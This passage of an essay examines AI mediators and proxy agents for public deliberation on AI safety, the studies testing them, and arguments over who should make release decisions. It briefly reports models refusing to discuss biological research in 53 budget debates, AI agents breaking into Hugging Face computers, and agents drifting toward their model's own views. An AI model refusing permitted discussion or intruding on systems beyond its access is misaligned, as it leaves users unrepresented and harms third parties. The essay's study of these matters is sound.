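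5. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account. The participants rank them, and finally choose between the old winner and the new one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the predicted vote contributed most to people's support for the statements.

The experiments involved 5,734 British residents. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These amateur mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. A separate set of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether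 the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine. It didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

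The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, rising to 36% after the criticisms. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 formed a representative sample of the population and took part in a "virtual citizens' assembly" over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly didn't hear from experts, and the machine can't check facts. This would be a serious gap in a debate about AI safety, because five people who all misunderstand a test result could endorse a statement that repeats their mistake.

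### Larger groups and vaguer statements

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine only on small groups. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one on the common ground within each group of ten tables, and finally combine those ten statements into one. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage. The paper warns that statements written to win a large crowd's approval may be short and bland. It is also hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the model invented.

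Low and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried ten ways of writing a joint statement. Two AI judges gave the method that agents most often recognised as representing their users 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. When the researchers told a single model to be specific, the scores were 2.9 and 3.9, but fewer agents accepted the result. A vote like this would probably favour a statement such as "Developers should test their models responsibly", which wouldn't require any developer to change anything.

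Some critics object to the search for consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around the goal of consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record disagreements, which would help people prepare for a vote or negotiation. That is a reasonable answer, although a system that picks statements by predicted approval has to be set up to record disagreements.

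People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The respondents hadn't seen such a system work and might change their minds if they did. But if sceptics stay away from a debate about AI safety, the people who remain will be unusually comfortable with AI.

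### Accepting a decision after losing the vote

Fulay and colleagues tried to help people accept decisions that go against them, an acceptance political scientists call losers' consent. In their experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. An AI interviewer had questioned about half of them for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half saw a chart of where other participants stood, and could hear recordings of people with different views describing their experiences. The researchers then told everyone that the decision had gone against them, a result they had fixed in advance.

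People who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better. They also said they were more willing to comply, but that effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The interview made people feel heard. But the chart raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so took losing harder.

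In this experiment, the participants' votes had no effect on the result, yet the chart made people trust the result more. That should worry anyone who wants public input to affect decisions, because a developer could use the same design to win acceptance for a release it had already decided on.

### Agents that debate while their users are away

Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a public website where AI agents representing users debate one another. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins new debates at intervals she chooses, writes an opinion in her name and ranks the statements that agents propose. She can correct any of this afterwards. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent.

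When agents worked only from their notes, their opinions were more alike than when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. The average similarity between two opinions in the same debate was 0.745 with notes alone and 0.649 after interviews, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model gives its own usual answer when it lacks information about the user's view.

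Only 8 of the 91 people with an agent on the site ever revised one of their agent's opinions, although users received weekly emails asking them to check one. Some of the others were presumably satisfied. But correcting an agent's notes affects only future debates, so a user whose agent has misrepresented her in ten earlier debates has to find and fix each one herself.

### Debating AI safety budgets by proxy

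In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. All eight of them list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Anthis also lists the University of Chicago. They call their representatives "pluralistic agents".

The researchers first tested the system on simulated people, played by a language model. In 1,000 debates, agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents, a subject chosen because of the recent break-ins. In every debate, the agents agreed as early as the procedure allowed, and 916 of the 1,000 sets of rules required human approval for some actions. To get more disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. On cybersecurity, for example, the agents had to divide a budget between securing computer systems with AI, making companies pay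 for attacks carried out with their AI, certifying companies' AI, and giving people tools to protect themselves.

The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one wanted by the person the agent represented. Suppose she wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity score is 100 − 20 = 80 points.

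Anthis and colleagues ran 6,000 of these debates and kept 5,947, because in the other 53 a model refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied the instructions that each agent received, its place in the speaking order and the model it ran on. They then repeated the experiment with agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models, for which they give more detailed figures:

| What varied | Effect on influence in the main experiment | Size of the effect with Gemini models |
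|---|---|---|
| Longer messages | More influence | 0.36 points for every 10 words |
| Less cooperation | More influence | 0.34 points for each step on a ten-point scale |
| Stating the person's preferred figures | More influence | 2.45 points |
| Exaggerating those figures | More influence, but less than accurate figures | 2.12 points, not significantly different from accurate figures |
| Speaking later in the round | More influence | 0.44 points for each place |
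| More analytical arguments | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The underlying model | Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least | 1.28 points between the strongest and weakest |

These effects look small, but the benefit of having an agent at all is also small. In the Gemini test, the final budget's similarity to what a person wanted was 75.0 points if her agent had taken part and 68.8 if it hadn't, a difference of 6.2 points. Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, more than half that difference.

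### What it means to recover 68% of a gap

The researchers then recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, and registered their hypotheses in advance. After they excluded those who failed an attention check, 746 people remained. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a budget on a different AI topic each time:

- In direct discussion, she debated the budget herself with four AI agents that played other people.
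- With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed her and then debated the other four on her behalf.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed her and wrote the budget alone, using her answers and four simulated interviews.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% is the share of the difference between the two satisfaction scores, not the share of people who were satisfied.

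The satisfaction figure matches the results of a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. On it, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI, and the agents scored 0.26 above it:

*0.26 ÷ 0.38 = 0.68*

For fairness, the same calculation is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 83%, which differs from the published 82% only because of rounding. The study had two other measures of satisfaction, and the agents did worse on both:

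| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison of all three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The percentage also depends on how satisfied people were with the single AI. If their satisfaction with it had been 0.3 standard deviations lower, the agents would have recovered 82% of the gap in satisfaction (0.56 ÷ 0.68), even with no change in how much people liked the agents.

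The study is also limited at the top of the ladder, because participants in direct discussion didn't talk to other people. It therefore can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, or even with a discussion among five people. When asked to choose hypothetically between being represented by an agent and debating other people, participants split evenly.

Ratings of fairness also can't establish that the process was fair, because participants couldn't see whether another agent got its way by talking more. Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one said their agent had been "steamrolled". About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

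Anthis and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend cautious use. They acknowledge that their simulated people were crude, that people who answer online surveys aren't typical, and that such a simple budget can't reveal much about how good a group's decision is. The budgets were also imaginary, and none of the six topics was whether a company should release a model.

### Scale, translation and confidential information

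The best argument for these tools is that each extra person adds little cost. Enríquez and colleagues point out that adding a participant requires more computing but hardly any more staff. An agent could also read a long system card for someone without the time, then tell her which parts conflict with what she has said she cares about. This would let her follow many more safety decisions than she could alone.

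Translation is another advantage. Enríquez and colleagues cite research on models that translate between participants as they talk and simplify difficult language, so an Indonesian virologist and a Brazilian nurse could join the same debate. A mediator might make the usual errors of machine translation, and it might also misjudge what some people want. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model that predicts votes in the Habermas Machine may be less accurate for people who write in other languages or in non-standard English. They tested the system only on people in Britain.

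Anthis and colleagues also suggest that agents could debate information that companies and governments can't share with the public. An agent might read the full results of a biological weapons test and argue for its user's level of caution without revealing the method. They did not test this, and it would be hard to do well. An agent that explains its position in detail may leak the secret, but without that detail its user can't tell whether it represented her properly. She would also have to trust whoever supplied the documents, probably the developer. For now, independent review seems safer.

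### Uneven influence and company control

Some of the uneven influence is easy to reduce. Organisers could cap the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and run every agent on the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's turns. It would be harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn. Participants with less cooperative agents were happier with being represented, so companies that sell agents would have a reason to make them stubborn, even though a debate in which every agent refuses to compromise is of little use.

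Running every agent on one model would make drift worse. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Mixing models may not solve this. Some Habermolt users ran their agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, and those agents wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents. Interviewing the user about the topic before each debate seems to help, but it takes up the time the agent was meant to save.

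Drift matters more when the model's developer is the one under scrutiny. Someone whose agent runs on Gemini would rely on Google's product to argue about how Google should test Gemini. This conflict of interest is like the one people face when they ask chatbots about their makers, and it can exist without deliberate bias. Models refused to finish 53 debates, under 1% of the total, but these refusals show that a developer's choices about what its model will discuss also limit what people can say through it.

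Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the ten projects on public input that OpenAI funded in 2023 and interviewed some of the teams. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. The same advice could benefit research on AI mediators and representatives. Google DeepMind staff wrote much of that research, and Michiel Bakker is an author of the Habermas Machine, Habermolt and losers' consent papers.

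People who delegate debate may also lose practice at it. Enríquez and colleagues reject delegation for this reason, arguing that people change their minds and come to understand opponents only by taking part themselves. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* also argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The evidence of harm is weak so far. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them, a real but small difference.

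That measure does not count the allies a person might meet at a public hearing. An AI agent speaking for her could make the same objection in a hundred debates without her ever learning who else agreed.

Researchers could use a stricter test of representation than asking people whether they felt satisfied. Low and colleagues describe a standard from earlier work, by which an agent represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the same result with the agent as it would have with the person. To apply this standard to AI safety, an organisation independent of the developers could have a few hundred people debate a real decision about releasing an AI system, have their agents debate it separately, and publish both results.

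## Whether safety decisions need public involvement to be legitimate

Suppose a few hundred people, or AI agents speaking for them, debated the planned release of an AI model and concluded that the developer should hold it back. The developer could answer that its own specialists understand the model better, or that elected legislators have already decided what the law requires. Political philosophers have defended both answers. Others argue that people deserve a say in any risk they have to bear, or that including more people leads to better decisions.

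### Leaving it to competent people

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that nobody should have to live under high-stakes decisions made by incompetent people. He was writing about badly informed voters, but the argument looks even stronger for frontier AI, where a mistake could kill many people and few outsiders can judge the test results. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people in the industry take a similar view. They want companies to get the engineering right while independent evaluators question them, much as auditors check a company's accounts.

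A stricter version holds that only results matter. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) quotes Holm's claim that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that makes referral decisions. On this view, someone who received the right decision has no grounds to object that she wasn't consulted.

David Estlund replied to arguments of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, but she still has to get the patient's consent. Sean Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that even if rule by the knowledgeable escaped the usual criticisms, it would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together.

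Specialists on AI also disagree so widely that someone has to choose which of them to believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, dismisses such fears. Resolving the disagreement takes more research, since a vote wouldn't reveal who is right, but a developer has to decide before the research is finished. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how cautious a society should be in the meantime.

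### What experts can settle about one release

Imagine a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Customers would use it to repair their systems, but criminals might use it to attack hospitals. The developer's evaluators estimate that releasing it would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that closes hospitals across a country and does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. If the expected benefit is $300 million, the developer should apparently release it.

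But the evaluators' evidence is also compatible with an added risk from 0.1 to 5 percentage points. At 5 points the expected cost is $500 million, and the answer reverses. The evaluators can report this range, but they can't prove that the developer should act on the middle of it.

| Step in the decision | What specialists can settle | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which dangers to test for | Which dangers are technically plausible | Which harms matter enough to delay a release |
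| Testing the model | Whether it can find and exploit the flaws in the test | Little, once everyone accepts the test |
| Estimating the added risk | The range that fits the evidence | Whether to plan for the middle or the worst end |
| Adding up costs and benefits | How many attacks and repairs to expect | How much saved money makes up for a patient's death |
| Comparing winners and losers | That customers gain and patients bear much of the risk | Whether that exchange is fair |
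| Setting a limit | What each possible limit would cost to meet | How much risk is acceptable |
| Checking the model against the limit | Whether it probably passes | How sure they must be before they say so |

The last row shows why facts and values are hard to separate completely. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before accepting a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. An evaluator who writes that a safeguard is "adequate" has therefore made a judgement about acceptable risk. She can avoid much of that judgement by reporting what she measured and how uncertain it is, and letting someone with the authority to do so decide whether the safeguard is adequate.

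British nuclear regulation has done fairly well at separating the question of how much risk is tolerable from the question of whether a plant meets that limit. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could discuss them. The regulator did so in 1988, setting the upper limit for a member of the public near a large industrial hazard at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. People can debate that number without understanding how a reactor works, and engineers can then calculate whether a plant meets it.

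Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year, about a hundred times the British limit. It is a personal estimate for AI as a whole, so it can't be used as a test result for any single model. But if a limit were published, a developer would have to state and defend its own estimate to release a model.

The American debate about who should get donated kidneys was also about values. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first but later had to include patients and donor families, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Specialists could predict how many years of life an allocation rule would save, but they couldn't settle whether a 30-year-old should go ahead of a 65-year-old because she would probably live longer with the kidney.

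### Himmelreich's case for elected government

Legislators, and the regulators they set up, already have the authority to make such choices. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks they should keep it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI, and gives five reasons:

1. The call has weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimation.
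2. It overlaps with existing institutions.
3. Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains Himmelreich's first reason in more detail. Participation is slow and expensive, and may even lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It is justified where a power coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these conditions. For example, a court that buys sentencing software was already coercive, and the law already governs it.

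Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it and nobody can opt out. That sense is too broad. People can't easily opt out of the electricity grid either, but few conclude that everyone should help design it. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply. They point out that AI created a new power in search engines and social networks, rather than just assisting an old one, because these owe their influence to their algorithms.

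Frontier models are a harder case for Himmelreich's argument than court software. Court software helps an institution use powers it already has, but OpenAI had no authority over the Hugging Face computers its agents broke into. A release can expose people to harm from a company they have never dealt with. Still, a factory that pollutes a river also harms strangers, and most countries deal with that through regulators and courts. So the incident supports stronger public control of AI, but it doesn't show that the public has to take part in the decisions directly.

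Himmelreich's most practical point is that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" (quoted in Wielinga and Buijsman). An open process may therefore give more influence to people who already have plenty of it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which helps with money but not with connections or confidence.

He wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions, so he isn't defending the present arrangements either. For AI safety, the improvement could be a regulator that can stop a release, must publish its reasons, and is answerable to a court. His second objection, that participation is redundant, is weak until such a regulator exists.

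Legislatures can give regulators powers to use later, which helps answer the obvious worry that government is too slow because developers release new models faster than laws can be passed. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. None consulted the public, because earlier laws had already given them the authority. China and the European Union also didn't have to wait for the United States, where Boeing builds its aircraft. An AI model is harder to withdraw from use than an aircraft, however, especially once people have downloaded copies.

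### A say for everyone at risk

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to take part in making it. By this standard, a woman in Nairobi should have a say in what a Californian company may release, because an AI agent could reach her bank as easily as a bank in San Francisco, but she can't vote in any election that decides it. AISIG's blog post *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* traces the principle to Robert Dahl and applies it to AI safety. It argues that a few companies shouldn't decide alone what counts as safe, since AI will affect virtually everyone.

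People who accept this principle think the woman deserves a say even if it doesn't improve the decision. Wielinga and Buijsman base a similar claim on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination, in which some people determine the conditions of other people's actions, and those people have no influence in return. If a company decides how much danger strangers must live with and never has to listen to them, it doesn't treat them as equals, however careful it is.

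Taken literally, though, the principle includes far too many people. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can know who a decision will affect until it has been made. He concluded that everyone who might be affected would have to be included, which means nearly everybody in nearly every decision. If each of them also had a veto, any one person could block a project such as an airport. Defenders can reply that people should have influence in proportion to what they stand to lose, and that having a say can mean having the right to object and get an answer. This weaker version is more convincing, and is close to what contestability requires.

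National borders make even the weaker version difficult to organise. *Crossed Wires*, a column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, argues for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. But many governments wouldn't hold a free vote, and a global majority could accept a risk that falls mainly on a small country. A more modest option already exists under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which participating governments support by running offices that accept complaints from people in other countries. A Kenyan group could complain to the American office about an American developer, but the office can only offer mediation, and the company may decline to take part.

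People also can't accept a risk that nobody will describe to them. Developers have good reasons to keep dangerous methods secret, but those reasons don't justify withholding the risk limit they use or whether a model met it.

People not yet born can't take part, though they have the most to lose from extinction. A government can appoint someone to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review how public bodies make decisions and recommend changes but can't block anything. Such a representative has to guess what later generations would want. They might want AI developers to be cautious, or they might want the medicines that caution would delay. Most plausibly, they would want present generations to avoid mistakes that nobody can undo. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly conclude that people have real control over irreversible decisions only if someone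 can intervene beforehand.

### Whether more people decide better

Hélène Landemore argues for wide participation because large and varied groups tend to make better decisions than small groups of similar people, a reason that even someone who cares only about results could accept. A Democracy Journal review of her work mentions Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess an ox's weight at a country fair. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the right answer was 1,198.

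An older mathematical argument, Condorcet's jury theorem, shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648*

So the group does slightly better than any one member, and with 101 people the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Errors also have to be independent. If the same misleading video fools everyone, adding people doesn't help.

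Landemore's argument relies more on a group's diversity than on its size, because people who think differently tend to make different mistakes. This argument is more plausible for some parts of a release decision than for others. The public's average guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe is worth little, because nobody has seen one, whereas most visitors to a country fair had seen an ox. But a nurse may know that her ward can't work for an hour without its computers, and the evaluators in the hospital example may not. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* makes a similar case for local knowledge, but warns that the people involved and the subject of the decision must be chosen carefully.

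In *How to really democratize AI*, Annette Zimmermann accepts that democracies often decide badly and that misinformation makes this worse, but argues that control by company boards is worse still. The essay does not compare the record of boards with that of legislatures or assemblies, so it leaves the matter open. Her remedy for bad democratic decisions is to repair the newsrooms and activist groups that help the public to judge. She also replies to people who think democratic control of AI is impossible that their fatalism helps to keep power where it is. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but allows that democratization may have real drawbacks.

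In a book reviewed by The Nation (2026), Landemore writes that "Electoral democracy is beyond repair" and proposes that ordinary people govern in place of politicians. The Knight First Amendment Institute disagrees with this kind of model because it leaves out competition between organised groups. People who lose an election have a reason to accept the result if their party may win the next one, but people who dislike an assembly's decision on AI have no comparable prospect because the assembly disbands afterwards.

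In August 2026 she published a plan for a worldwide consultation on AI. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three tiers:

1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators.
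3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the text.

The first tier is Landemore's answer to the problem of speed. As evidence that it is feasible, she points to Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But Anthropic left the writing of Claude's new "constitution", published in January, to a small internal team with some outside advice.

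She concedes that users of chatbots don't represent humanity, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison works for a statement of principles, which people can amend, but less well for the release of a dangerous model, because a catastrophe would leave no time for corrections.

The more serious danger is that companies will control the result, because they would own the platforms, the models that summarise the answers, and the data. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having several models debate one another, and wants the United Nations to run the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process. That safeguard comes late, since the first draft would already have set the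 agenda. It would be safer for an independent body to write the questions and hold the answers from the beginning.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* describes OpenAI's earlier programme of public input as more like "market research masquerading as a public good". The programme was purely advisory and had no connection to release decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that the public would have real power only if it could refuse an AI system altogether, an option organisers often don't offer.

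### Whether being heard makes people accept a decision

Companies and governments also have a practical reason to involve the public, because people may more readily accept a decision they dislike if they had a say in it. Wielinga and Buijsman summarise decades of psychological research which found that people were more satisfied with an outcome, even an unfavourable one, when they thought the process was fair.

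In one such experiment, published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students goals for a work task. Some students could comment before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their comments could not change the goal, rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

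Wielinga and Buijsman describe a similar result from a study by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of them changed nothing. This may be because people felt heard, or because they tried the alternatives and found that none was better.

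In a 2010 study, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either at meetings of representatives or by direct vote. Villagers who could vote directly were much more satisfied, although the two methods led to similar projects.

However, giving people more opportunity to express their views doesn't always make it easier for them to accept a decision they oppose. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, seeing a chart of other people's views raised trust among people on the losing side, but much less if they had also given a long interview.

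Most people will never sit on a panel, so their reaction to decisions that involve one also matters. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) described different decision processes to 3,102 Belgians. Support for the political system tended to be higher if the government had consulted a mini-public and adopted its advice than if politicians had decided alone. If the government had rejected the advice, support was lower than if there had been no mini-public. A developer that convenes a panel and then ignores its advice may therefore end up with less public support than one that never convenes a panel.

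Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that people usually care more about the result of a decision than about how it was made. In their large set of experiments, liking the outcome was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted it. Consultation will therefore probably not reconcile opponents to a dangerous release.

These experiments measure perceived fairness, which differs from moral legitimacy. The students who commented too late had no influence, and neither did the votes in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues. People felt better about both processes, but the organisers gained no right to decide for them. Conversely, most people may resent a law that a properly elected legislature passed after open debate. Evidence about acceptance can help a regulator design a process that people will use, but it can't settle who should make the final decision.

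### What the 2026 proposals would open to challenge

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders use it rightfully. These experiments measure legitimacy in the same sense. Abiri argues that good performance doesn't create this belief. For example, social media gave people far more ways to speak, but they still questioned why a few companies should make the rules.

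Abiri proposes three principles. Under integration, institutions people already recognise, such as legislatures, regulators or professional bodies, adopt the important rules for AI. Familiarity requires plain rulebooks, a record of changes, and reasons given in a form people in each country are used to. Under contestation, anyone affected by an AI-backed decision can ask for an impartial review, with a published deadline and a remedy if the decision was wrong. He doesn't think one global design could work, because people in different countries trust different institutions.

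The weakness of Abiri's definition is that a convincing pretence could satisfy it. He cites research from China in which legal form alone made policies, including censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate. He also warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which companies publish policies and hold consultations that change nothing. But if the public is convinced, his definition gives him little ground for objecting, and he would need to appeal to the moral sense of legitimacy as well.

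Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned with who can stop a dangerous system. They want every important decision to have a named owner and a record of who objected beforehand and what happened to the objection. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary, because the record's existence should never be secret, even if its contents are. Developers would also publish how long they take to build and check a system, so everyone could see when checks are falling behind, as they would be if building took two months and checking took three.

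Under the proposal, companies would at first only publish this information, which one laboratory could do alone. Later, a contract would give the supervisor power to stop a system, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. This order makes the proposal easy to start, but until the contract is in place, the supervisor could only read and report.

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human rights organisation IHRB, starts with the people who live near data centres. It recommends agreements that communities can enforce against companies on issues such as pollution and local jobs. For frontier models, it recommends independent audits and disclosing risks before release, but doesn't describe how outsiders could use them to object.

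| Proposal | What people could challenge | Who could do it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abiri | A decision made with AI, or the rules behind it | Anyone affected; petitioners for a rule change | Reversal, correction or compensation; a reasoned reply to petitions |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Training, releasing or continuing to run a system | Staff beforehand; an outside supervisor | A recorded answer at first, later a stop; a public review after serious harm |
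| Landemore | The purposes and limits of AI in general | Chatbot users, then participants in online forums and assemblies | A text with moral weight but no legal force |
| IHRB | Data centre projects; the risks of frontier models | Host communities; auditors | Enforceable local agreements; none specified for models |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of such arrangements on a scale. Legitimacy is "strong" where a deliberative legislative process authorised the arrangement and decision-makers give public reasons, and "failing" where private actors exercise quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A release under California's SB 53 would probably rate as "strained", because legislators approved the disclosure rules but the company still sets its own criteria for release.

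In the hospital example, Abiri's second look would help a patient only if an AI-backed decision affected her personally, and a release has small effects on millions of people before it seriously harms any of them. She could petition for a stricter rule, but she could not challenge the release of this model. Under the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the developer's staff and the supervisor could object in time, but the patient could only read a summary. Neither proposal gives a patients' group the right to ask, before the release, whether the evaluators had considered hospitals. A legislature could add that right by letting recognised groups put such questions to the supervisor, which would have to give a reasoned answer by a short deadline, with an exception for emergencies.
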